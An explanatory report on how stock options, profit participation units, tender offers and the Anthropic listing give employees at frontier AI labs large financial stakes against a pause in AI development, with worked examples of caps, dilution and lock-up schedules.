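# Employee Equity and Tender Offers as Financial Stakes Against Pausing Frontier AI Development

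## Stock pay at AI labs and what a pause would interrupt

The companies that build the most capable AI models pay their staff in both salary and stock, and at some of them the stock is by far the larger part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. At the listing price, its roughly 5,300 employees held stock awards worth an estimated $232 billion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private but also pays heavily in stock. Some of these employees think the technology they are building could do enormous harm, and that their employers should be ready to stop building stronger models for a while if the danger grows. Such a pause would probably lower the value of the stock, so the people best placed to say whether one is needed stand to lose a lot of money if it happens.

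### Shares, options and vesting

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. A company's valuation is the value of all its shares at the price investors paid for some of them. If a company has 100 million shares and an investor buys a small portion at $10 each, its valuation is $1 billion, even though the investor paid only a fraction of that amount.

Employees mostly receive promises of shares. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give the employee a share for free once certain conditions are met. Both usually vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually over several years. On an even four-year schedule, someone who leaves after two years gives up half. The term "equity" covers all of these, as well as contractual claims that behave like ownership,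 such as the profit participation units that OpenAI used to give its staff.

Suppose an engineer joins the company above and gets 10,000 options with an exercise price of $10, along with 5,000 RSUs. Four years later everything has vested. Before tax, the package is then worth:

| Share price | 10,000 options | 5,000 RSUs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $10 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
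| $25 | $150,000 | $125,000 | $275,000 |
| $50 | $400,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 |

Options magnify changes in the share price. A fall from $50 to $25 halves the value of the RSUs but cuts the value of the whole package by 58 percent. The effect is smaller when the exercise price is far below the share price, as it usually is for early employees. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, against a listing price of $83. An option at that exercise price is worth about $80, and its value rises and falls by almost the same percentage as a share's.

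Dilution occurs when a company issues new shares and existing holders end up with a smaller percentage of it. If the example company sells 25 million new shares at $50, the engineer's 15,000 shares fall from 0.015 percent of the company to 0.012 percent. The engineer loses no money, because the company gains $1.25 billion in cash. Dilution costs existing holders money only when the company issues new shares for less than they are worth, and the typical example is shares given to staff.

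The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's listing. When it set the price, Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares, of which about 956 million were new and the rest came from existing holders. The banks running the sale then exercised their right to another 147 million, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, according to the closing notice (Anthropic, 2026). The first version of the prospectus, the document a company files for investors before listing, did not state how many shares already existed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated that there were about 16.9 billion, including shares promised but not yet issued, because the 846.8 million shares Anthropic had put into a public benefit fund made up 5 percent of the company. The 1.1 billion new shares therefore cut each existing stake by about 6 percent. They also brought the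 total to about 18 billion shares, which at $83 each value the company at about $1.5 trillion.

### Why the labs pay this way

The standard explanation for paying employees in stock is that young companies are short of cash. OpenAI fits this explanation fairly well. *OpenAI’s financials have leaked* (Edwards, 2026) reported losses of $21 billion against revenue of $13 billion. A company in that position can still hire expensive researchers by offering them a share of its future value.

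Retention explains Anthropic's stock pay in late 2026 better than a shortage of cash does. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings and Anthropic's chief executive and president, each draw a salary of $1.4 million. According to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), each also received about 2.9 million RSUs during 2026, worth roughly $240 million at the listing price. The RSUs vest quarterly over several years, and only while the two remain at the company. Lower-ranking staff hold smaller sums but have the same kind of incentive to stay.

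Stock also gives staff and owners a shared interest in growth, which is uncontroversial at most companies. It is awkward at an AI lab because much of what raises the share price is the expectation of stronger models, and some employees have the job of finding out whether those models are safe to build. Anthropic's leaders seem to have noticed that money can crowd out other motives. Fore writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, and that Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money ahead of mission. The interview question is a weak filter, because candidates know which answer the interviewer hopes for.

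### How much the staff hold

*Anthropic’s IPO* (Fore, 2026) puts the total value of Anthropic's employee equity at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million per employee. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) shows the calculation. The total is 1.774 billion shares under option plus 1.027 billion RSUs, multiplied by $83 per share, and the average divides that total by 5,300 people. The total does not subtract the cost of exercising the options, about $5.2 billion, or the tax staff would owe.

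Nearly all of the $232 billion in options and RSUs belongs to people other than Anthropic's seven founders. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them, roughly 10 percent of the company by Lichtenberg's count, and they own nearly all of those shares outright. Those shares are neither options nor RSUs, so the founders' main fortune of about $140 billion comes on top of the $232 billion. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of that fortune. They also have some options and RSUs. Every such award that Gerut lists by number, added up without allowing for overlap, comes to about 7 million shares per founder and 50 million for all seven, which is less than 2 percent of the pool.

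The total is still an imprecise measure of what current employees own. It excludes shares that ordinary employees bought by exercising options, just as it excludes founders' shares, so it is too low. Some of the outstanding options may belong to people who have left, in which case the amount per current employee is too high. The prospectus gives only aggregate counts, so an outsider cannot tell how far these errors cancel.

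The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has at stake. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) reports outside estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, about 2,800 more than $10 million, and about 600 more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half of the 5,300 employees, the median employee holds a little more than $10 million, perhaps a quarter of the average. The few hundred people at the top pull the average up, and they are there mostly because they joined early. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024. People who joined in 2023 hold nine-figure stakes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*, while someone who joined in 2026 received awards at a price that already reflected most of the growth. These estimates come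 from an outside firm's model and deserve some caution. Fore, citing CNBC, puts at least 400 people above $100 million, compared with IANS's 600, but no plausible correction would make the distribution even.

Cameron puts the first day's closing price at $97.17, which raised the value of the same pool of awards by about $40 billion, to more than $270 billion. The gain averaged $7.5 million per employee. Most of the gain was on paper, since Fore notes that staff other than the founders could sell no more than a tenth of their stock on the first day.

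No comparable total exists for OpenAI, which has not published a prospectus. The firmest figures come from the accounts of its British subsidiary. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people. Haines (2026), in *OpenAI UK Ltd Posts £2.3m Average Pay for 110 Staff*, splits most of that sum into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares. The shares come to about £1.5 million per person, nearly twice the salary. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because it is the cost of a single year, whereas Anthropic's is the value of awards accumulated over several years as the share price rose. Pay in the London office also may not be typical of the company.

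Past sales give a minimum value for the stock OpenAI's staff have held. *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company bought back almost $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. Two months earlier, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the total already cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion.

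AI researchers at Google and Meta also receive stock, sometimes a great deal of it, but Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. A halt in building stronger models would leave search, YouTube and Instagram running, though it would still hurt both stocks because investors now expect a good deal from AI. Both companies have also traded publicly for years, so employees can generally sell shares soon after they vest and put the money elsewhere. A Google researcher with $10 million in Alphabet shares therefore has much less to fear from a pause than an Anthropic researcher with $10 million in Anthropic shares.

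### What a pause would interrupt

A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in building stronger models. During a pause, a company could still sell the models it already has. Unless it had to lay people off, it would keep paying salaries, and stock awards would continue to vest on schedule.

A pause would interrupt growth, which is most of what shareholders have paid for. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, according to EconoTimes. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 34 times that revenue, annualized. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the company must grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". The growth is also supposed to come from the activity that a pause would stop. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI systems take over the work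 of building their successors, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

How much a pause would hurt a company's shareholders depends on who else pauses. A company that pauses unilaterally risks losing time, and also customers and researchers, to rivals that carry on. In a mild case of this, EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, safeguards against the theft of its models delayed its frontier training by more than a month. In a coordinated pause the rivals stop together, so none falls behind, although all of them may be worth less if investors had counted on rapid progress. A government could also order a pause. An order that binds the whole industry would affect shareholders much as a coordinated pause would. An order against one company would be much like a unilateral pause, except that the company could not choose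 when to end it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had gone further, committing the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran the safety measures the policy required. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and a narrower promise to delay, which applies only if Anthropic judges both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

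The company said it made the change because stopping alone would cede ground to less responsible developers, and it made the same argument to investors in October. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers do not, but will adopt the rest of a set of measures called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. This may well be sound strategy, but it is also the position that costs shareholders least, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these explains the company's choice.

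Employees do not decide on a pause by themselves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated public purpose. A separate trust elects most of the board, and Anthropic intends its trustees to be "financially disinterested". Employees other than the founders get a special class of stock that carries votes on a few matters and has no monetary value. Mowshowitz notes that these votes let founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees' informal influence is probably larger, since they run the tests that show whether a model is dangerous and can object inside the company, speak in public or resign.

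Anthropic wants the trustees who choose most of its directors to have no money at stake, but those directors rely on the findings of employees whose median stake is more than $10 million. Stakes that large could make staff either less or more willing to back a pause. People with that much to lose would presumably be slow to call for one. But employees who have already sold enough stock to live on may feel freer to speak than colleagues who need the next pay cheque, and a warning from someone who stands to lose millions by it is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

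## How OpenAI's profit participation units worked

Until October 2025, OpenAI's staff held profit participation units (PPUs) rather than shares. PPUs were contractual claims on profits OpenAI might one day make, and their payouts were capped. In theory, such a cap makes staff less eager to race, because someone who has already reached it gains nothing from further growth, but OpenAI removed the cap before it had any profits to distribute.

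### A nonprofit with no shares to give

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. A nonprofit has no owners, so it could not offer employees equity. It could still pay high salaries. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, earned $1.9 million a year in the early years. But computing costs had reached tens of millions of dollars, and the nonprofit had received only a fraction of the $1 billion its donors had pledged.

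In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise capital and offer recruits "startup-like equity" (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees would receive a capped return, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. The subsidiary started as a limited partnership, and by 2023 the business was in a limited liability company (LLC). Neither form needs shares, because a contract can set out who receives which part of the profits. Weiss (2026) explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the founders of an LLC can also rewrite or remove the duties its managers owe to investors.

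OpenAI used that freedom to rank its mission above its investors and staff. Both groups signed agreements accepting that the mission came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission conflicted with those financial interests, including decisions on payouts. OpenAI also said that, to avoid a race, it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors then got nothing. A PPU holder had therefore agreed in advance that OpenAI might pause and leave the units worthless. The agreement made a pause easier to defend in court, but the holder would still have lost the money.

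### From grant to payout

Employees held their profit participation units (PPUs) in Aestas Management Company, which held matching units in Aestas, LLC. Under the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly portions over the next three years. Unlike stock options, PPUs had no exercise price, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) by the wealth adviser Aspiriant.

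Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity* compares PPUs to profits interests, a common form of pay in LLCs. The holder of a profits interest shares only in growth above a base value, usually the company's value on the day of the grant. Aspiriant's description of the tax treatment fits this design, since gains on PPUs typically count as capital gains, whereas a free grant of full value would normally count as income. Job offers, however, put a dollar value on the units from the start, as they would for RSUs. The base value of individual grants is not public, but it would make little difference for early employees because the company has grown so much in value since.

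Profits were to go out in a fixed order. Kahn and Fortune (2023) describe it from documents drawn up for Microsoft's investment of January 2023:

1. Some early backers, called "first close partners" in the documents, would get their original money back.
2. Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered the $13 billion it was putting in.
3. Microsoft's share would then drop to 49 percent until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Employees and the other venture investors would together take another 49 percent until they had received about $150 billion.
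4. Once both limits had been reached, all further profits would go to the nonprofit.

Employees were far down the order of payment. For them and the venture investors to collect $150 billion from a 49 percent share, OpenAI would have had to distribute more than $300 billion in the third stage alone. At the time, it was projecting a loss of $544.5 million for 2022.

### How far the cap applied to staff

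In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cap returns for both employees and investors, and that it would negotiate the limit with each of them in advance. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and later limits were lower. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the public evidence, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits". Microsoft's terms fit that description, since its $92 billion cap was about seven times its $13 billion investment.

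An investor's cap was a multiple of the money invested. Employees invested no money, so their cap was presumably a multiple of their units' value at grant. According to an unofficial guide for job candidates, the employee cap was ten times that value, and new hires could not sell for two years. The tenfold figure is plausible but poorly documented, and the online post describes the staff terms as unclear. The $150 billion limit is better documented, but it covered staff and outside investors together, so it does not show how much any one employee could earn.

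### What one grant was worth

Suppose an employee received a grant in 2023 with a base value of $27 billion, roughly the valuation at which investors bought staff units that year, according to The Information. The grant entitles the employee to 0.01 percent of any growth above the base. In a job offer, this grant would be valued at $2.7 million, so a tenfold cap would limit it to $27 million. The table assumes full vesting and ignores dilution.

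| OpenAI's valuation | Growth above the base | Grant without a cap | Grant with a tenfold cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $27 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $157 billion (late 2024) | $130 billion | $13 million | $13 million |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $473 billion | $47.3 million | $27 million |

These amounts are the grant's value on paper. If no buyer appears and OpenAI distributes no profit, the employee receives nothing, however high the valuation.

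The first page of the Aestas agreement warns that the company "may never make a profit" and is free to put all its cash flow back into research. Holders could not sell their units without the company's consent. In practice they depended on tender offers, organized sales in which investors bought units from staff. The manager of Aestas, an OpenAI company that Altman headed, decided the timing and price of each tender offer, who could take part, and how many vested units staff could sell. Fortune noted in 2023 that resale could bring investors a return sooner than OpenAI's profits would, and the same was true for staff.

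PPU holders were therefore more exposed to a pause than the formal terms suggest. A profit claim sounds like something that would survive a pause, since a company that stops training expensive new models might even become profitable sooner. But what staff could actually turn into money was the price the next investor would pay, and that price depended on expected growth. A pause could have lowered the price, or led investors to stay away altogether. (OpenAI could also cancel units in some circumstances, which gave departing staff another reason for caution.)

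### Why a cap weakens the reward for extreme success

The grant in the table reaches its tenfold cap when OpenAI is worth $297 billion. Suppose the company can choose between a careful plan that is certain to bring it to that value and a reckless plan with a 10 percent chance of making it worth $3 trillion and a 90 percent chance of leaving it worthless. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth slightly more to the employee, $29.7 million on average compared with $27 million for the careful plan. The cap lowers the reckless plan's average to $2.7 million and leaves the careful plan's value unchanged.

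The cap also changes how much an employee would lose from a pause. If a pause cut OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion to $300 billion, the employee without a cap would lose $20 million and the capped employee would lose nothing. If the valuation fell to $150 billion, the employee without a cap would lose $35 million and the capped employee would lose $14.7 million.

Weiss expects caps to make people who cannot gain much from future growth averse to all financial risk. They may then resist any plan that gives up value today for a larger gain later, as stricter safety standards often do. This objection is fair for an employee close to the cap, who would bear the cost of a delay but get none of the extra value if the delay made the company stronger. It is weaker for an employee far above the cap, who can afford a large fall in the valuation. That employee's financial interest is to sell at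 the next tender offer and stop worrying about the price.

Most staff probably never reached the cap. Someone hired at a valuation of $300 billion would have needed OpenAI to pass $3 trillion before a tenfold cap limited their gains. If the cap applied to each grant separately, as the unofficial guide implies, each new grant would also have started with its full room to grow. The cap would have most weakened early employees' financial incentive to keep the company growing, while recent hires would have had nearly the same incentives as staff at any other startup.

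### The conversion to ordinary stock

Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 did so on the condition that it change its structure and remove the cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss cites. OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After public protest and scrutiny by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. The revised plan still replaced profit-sharing units with stock and removed the caps, The Information reported at the time.

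The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every holder now owns the same type of traditional stock, which "participates proportionally" as the company grows. The Foundation received 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent.

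Weiss is cautious about whether this removed the cap, because OpenAI's wording only suggests that it did. But stock that shares proportionally in all growth cannot have a cap in the ordinary sense, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the returns of employees and investors as uncapped. Aspiriant reports that newer grants are RSUs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut the wait before a new hire's first vesting from twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff in December that it was ending the wait.

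### Whether the cap ever held anyone back

OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so the cap never blocked a payment. It could still have limited what holders earned from selling their units before then, by lowering the price. A buyer takes over the seller's economic terms unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, so a unit should sell for less than its capped payout.

By October 2025, the stakes held by OpenAI's staff and investors were worth more than the January 2023 terms would ever have paid them. The Foundation's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion and the 47 percent belonging to staff and other investors at $235 billion. The 2023 terms capped the combined payout to staff and venture investors at about $150 billion. Microsoft's 27 percent was worth about $135 billion, while its payout under those terms was capped at $105 billion, including the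 return of its original investment.

This comparison is rough, because later investors negotiated their own caps, which added to the total. OpenAI had also reportedly agreed to raise the caps by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years and multiplied them almost fortyfold in twenty. Even so, the caps were starting to matter at about the time OpenAI gave them up, since a price of $500 billion is hard to explain unless buyers expected the caps to loosen or disappear.

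There is also little sign that the profit cap slowed the company down. OpenAI's valuation rose more than eighteenfold between the 2023 tender offer and the conversion, while the cap was formally in place. OpenAI might have moved faster without the cap, but this can't be tested. Staff could still sell to investors long before any profit arrived, and Weiss points out that a partner such as Microsoft could benefit from commercial deals and early access to technology, which the cap on investment returns did not restrict.

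The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become enormously profitable. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. If it had distributed $1 trillion under the January 2023 terms, staff and venture investors would have received $150 billion, Microsoft $105 billion, and the nonprofit most of the remaining $745 billion. Under the October 2025 percentages, staff and investors other than Microsoft would receive $470 billion and the Foundation $260 billion.

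One remnant of the old arrangement is that the Foundation will receive additional stock, diluting everyone else, if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That is a distant prospect for an employee deciding today whether to support a pause. The conversion has a more immediate effect on people with large holdings. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. That is about a fifth of the maximum that all of OpenAI's staff and venture investors could have received in total under the 2023 terms, and his stake is now uncapped.

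## Tender offers, buybacks and the Anthropic listing

Employees would keep the money from shares they had sold before a pause, so how much they would lose depends on how much they have already sold as well as on how much they still hold. But staff of a private company can rarely sell when they like. While Anthropic was private, it warned people against transferring its stock without its approval, according to Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI had to wait for a tender offer, in which either a group of outside investors or the company itself bought their shares. When the company is the buyer, the sale is called a buyback.

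### How a tender offer works

The company first decides who may sell. Both labs have usually set a two-year condition. When the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought OpenAI units in late 2024, staff could sell only units they had received at least two years earlier, CNBC reported at the time. Former staff are not always eligible, and OpenAI's power to exclude them gave it leverage over people who had quit.

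The company and the main buyer then agree on a price, normally the price per share in the latest funding round. SoftBank paid $210 a unit, in line with the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's round that autumn. A price from the last round can be months old, so if the company has grown quickly since then, staff may have good reason to think the offer is too low.

The company usually limits how much each person can sell, either in dollars or as a percentage of their holding. The limit spreads the buyers' money among more sellers and leaves everyone with a reason to stay at the company. US rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, so staff have some weeks to decide. If they offer more shares than the buyers want, the company generally cuts back every order in proportion. If they offer fewer, the buyers get fewer shares than they wanted. Employees keep whatever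 they don't sell, with no promise of another sale.

Employees' ability to sell shares during a pause could depend a good deal on who is buying. Outside investors might stay away, but a buyback requires only the company's own cash. A company with large reserves could keep buying shares from its staff throughout a pause, which would reduce the financial harm to them, while one that was losing money would more likely keep its cash.

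### The main sales

The table lists the largest sales as the financial press reported them. A dash means there is no firm public figure.

| Date | Company | Buyer | Valuation | Total sold | Limit per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned late 2023, completed early 2024 | OpenAI | Investors led by Thrive Capital | about $86 billion | — | $10 million for current staff |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | SoftBank | $157 billion | up to $1.5 billion | — |
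| 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic (buyback) | $61.5 billion | — | $2 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Thrive, SoftBank and others | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Outside investors | $350 billion | less than investors wanted | — |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI (buyback) | $852 billion | almost $7 billion | — |

The first of these sales was still pending when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so many of the employees who signed the letter demanding his return had a payout at risk.

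The October 2025 sale is the best documented. More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold an average of about $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, accounting for roughly a third of the total. The limit seems to have constrained only the largest holders, because OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion and staff used less than two thirds of that. CNBC's source said people inside the company took the low turnout as a vote of confidence.

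A buyback can use a valuation that is months old. OpenAI announced an $852 billion valuation after a funding round in March 2026, as NPR (2026) reported, and it bought shares from staff at the same valuation five months later.

Anthropic's valuation rose much faster between sales. The early 2026 offer valued the company at $350 billion, its last private funding round at $965 billion, and the November listing at about $1.5 trillion. Staff who sold in the early 2026 offer missed a more than fourfold rise in the valuation within the year. The share price rose somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares.

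Tender offers had turned only a small part of this wealth into cash. By June 2026, staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion, which is 6 percent of the $232 billion that the awards held by Anthropic's staff alone were worth at the listing price.

### What the listing let Anthropic's staff sell

A stock market listing replaces occasional tender offers with a market that is open every working day. Staff usually have to wait before selling, because the banks that run a listing ask insiders to accept a temporary ban on sales, called a lock-up. It customarily lasts 180 days, and Anthropic considered a longer one, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. It eventually chose a schedule that releases shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the restrictions cover about 15.5 billion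 shares, including options, RSUs and convertible notes.

| Date | Who can sell | How much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 19, 2026 | Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders | 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings, up to 315 million shares |
| December 15, 2026 to February 2, 2027 | Larger holders | about 1.3 billion shares, in four releases |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Staff, alongside other holders | another 35 percent of staff holdings |
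| About May 18, 2027 | Founders | 29 percent of their shares |

More shares are released after each earnings report until none are restricted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that the 10 percent limit applies to the staff group's total. Other conditions also apply. Recent hires whose awards had not yet vested had nothing to sell.

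The limit also gives a rough idea of how much stock the $232 billion leaves out. If 315 million shares are 10 percent of the group's holdings, the group holds about 3.15 billion shares. Options and RSUs account for 2.8 billion of these. Current and former staff and the other insiders in the group would own the remaining 350 million or so outright, and those shares would be worth about $29 billion at the listing price. This assumes that the group's total includes unvested awards, as the 15.5 billion figure appears to.

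Anthropic first marketed the shares at $70 to $78. Orders came to about six times the number on offer, and the banks set the price at $83, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The first public trade was at $111.50. Fortune reported that the stock closed at $81.91 four trading sessions later, 27 percent below that first trade, and was about 45 percent above the listing price by December 4. These swings happened within two weeks, with no pause in AI development.

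At the opening price, the 315 million shares were worth about $35 billion, two and a half times what staff at both labs had cashed out in all sales up to June combined. MarketWatch notes that 857 million shares were traded on the first day, so the market could have absorbed all 315 million. Ordinary employees do not have to report their trades, so the number staff sold is unknown.

Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, describes protesters outside the Nasdaq that morning calling for a freeze on AI. If a freeze had begun the next day, Anthropic's staff would still have held about nine tenths of their stock, even after selling everything the rules allowed.

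The founders, by contrast, each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering itself, at $83, for about $280 million. This was unusual for a large technology listing in 2026, since existing holders sold nothing in the SpaceX and Cerebras offerings, according to The Standard. Each founder kept between 239 million and 242 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026).

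The founders thus sold a smaller fraction of their stock than their employees could, about 1.4 percent in Dario Amodei's case. Personal security, however, depends on the amount of cash they received. Someone with $280 million in cash can live very comfortably whatever happens to the other $20 billion, so a pause would threaten a founder's influence and giving far more than their standard of living. A junior employee who sold 10 percent of a $2 million holding has $200,000 before tax, which is useful but not enough to replace a career.

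While some insiders were selling, Chris Liddell, a director who would have a say in any pause, bought 60,240 shares at the listing price, Novaknown reports. The purchase added about $5 million to his financial stake in the company.

### Two sales and one engineer

Selling shares makes an employee's wealth depend less on the company's growth, because a pause would not affect the cash already received. But the prospect of selling more shares later at a higher price gives the employee more to lose from a pause.

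Suppose an engineer has 100,000 vested shares and no other savings. The company holds a tender offer at $20 a share, and the engineer sells 20,000. A year later it holds another at $80, and the engineer sells 20,000 more. The fourfold rise is close to that of Anthropic's valuation in 2026. For simplicity, suppose too that a pause would halve the share price and that there is no tax. Pause exposure is the fraction of the engineer's wealth that a pause would destroy.

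| Moment | Cash | Value of shares | Total wealth | Loss from a pause | Pause exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first sale | $0 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | 50% |
| After the first sale | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | 40% |
| Before the second sale | $0.4 million | $6.4 million | $6.8 million | $3.2 million | 47% |
| After the second sale | $2.0 million | $4.8 million | $6.8 million | $2.4 million | 35% |

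By the end, the engineer's pause exposure has fallen from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the engineer has $2 million in cash, as much as their total wealth at the start. But a pause would now cost the engineer $2.4 million, up from $1 million at the start.

The engineer's fears probably determine which of these matters more. The cash relieves most of the worry for someone concerned about rent, school fees and finding another job, but two good sales have made a pause more painful for someone who thinks about the total they could have had.

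The table understates the second effect because it measures the loss from today's price. If the engineer is confident just after the first sale that the next one will be at $80, a pause that leaves the shares at $10 costs $70 a share compared with what the engineer expected. On 80,000 shares that is $5.6 million, seven times the loss in the table.

The price of a listed stock generally includes the growth people expect, so shareholders have little reason to count on a fourfold rise. This is less true of a tender offer price, which comes from a negotiation and may be months out of date. Employees who thought $350 billion was too low for Anthropic in early 2026 were right, although they could not have been sure.

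### Why the weeks before a sale are the worst time to pause

Suppose the company pauses the day before the second sale. The engineer has $400,000 in cash and 80,000 shares worth $40 each, for a total of $3.6 million. If the company pauses the day after the sale instead, the engineer has $2 million in cash and 60,000 shares at $40, for a total of $4.4 million. Delaying the pause until after the sale leaves the engineer $800,000 better off. The difference in cash is $1.6 million, and cash may be all the engineer can use for a while if no investor wants to buy shares during the pause.

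So an upcoming sale gives staff a reason to put off a pause even if they don't oppose one. One delay would be fairly harmless, but a growing company usually has another sale ahead, and an employee who always waits for the next one will in practice never support stopping. Employees can do this without being dishonest, because "Let's get one more round of test results first" is often a sensible thing to say, and it is easier to believe in the month before a payout.

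Anthropic's staff are in this position in the winter of 2026–27. An employee with $10 million in stock at the listing price, which is close to the median, could sell about $1 million on the first day and another $3.5 million after the 2026 results. If a pause halved the price just before those results, the second portion alone would bring in $1.75 million less.

The staged lock-up spreads this pressure over several dates. That is probably better than a single release date, which would give the whole workforce the same reason to wait. The pressure should fade once the last restrictions end. Staff will then be able to sell vested shares in most weeks, as Google employees can, and only their unvested shares will tie them to a future price.

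Even a fully open market won't help employees much when a pause becomes likely. US law generally forbids insiders to trade on important nonpublic information. Someone who learns from a confidential test that a new model may be too dangerous to release, and that the company may stop work on it, cannot legally sell shares first and report the result afterwards. The risk evaluators who find the problem are therefore among those least able to protect themselves from a fall in the share price. They can reduce their exposure only by selling routinely, before they have such information.

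### What holding on says about beliefs

Staff sold fewer shares than they could have at OpenAI in October 2025 and at Anthropic in early 2026. This may not reflect their views on AI risk, although anyone who expected disaster or a halt would have had a reason to sell.

The simplest explanation is that employees expected the share price to rise, as it did at both companies. Anthropic's staff could also expect a listing, since the company filed confidentially for one earlier in 2026. Anyone who sold at a $350 billion valuation gave up the chance of a better price within months.

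Low turnout in a tender offer is weak evidence that most eligible staff thought a pause was unlikely to cut the share price sharply in the near future. Someone who was sure that a pause would soon halve the price would have sold as much as possible.

An employee's decision to keep their shares is almost no evidence of whether they want a pause. An employee can believe that the whole industry ought to stop, put the chance of that happening this year at 2 percent, and reasonably keep the shares. The same employee might vote for a pause if given the choice. Selling is just as hard to interpret, since people sell to buy a house or because a financial adviser tells them to diversify.

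Other motives make decisions to hold even harder to interpret. Some people had enough cash from an earlier sale, and others wanted to delay a tax bill or planned to give their shares away. Many probably held by default because they never made a decision. A small number of people also dominate the totals. If 75 sellers can supply a third of an offer, a few dozen large holders can determine whether it looks like a success, and we can't infer from their choices what the safety researchers did.

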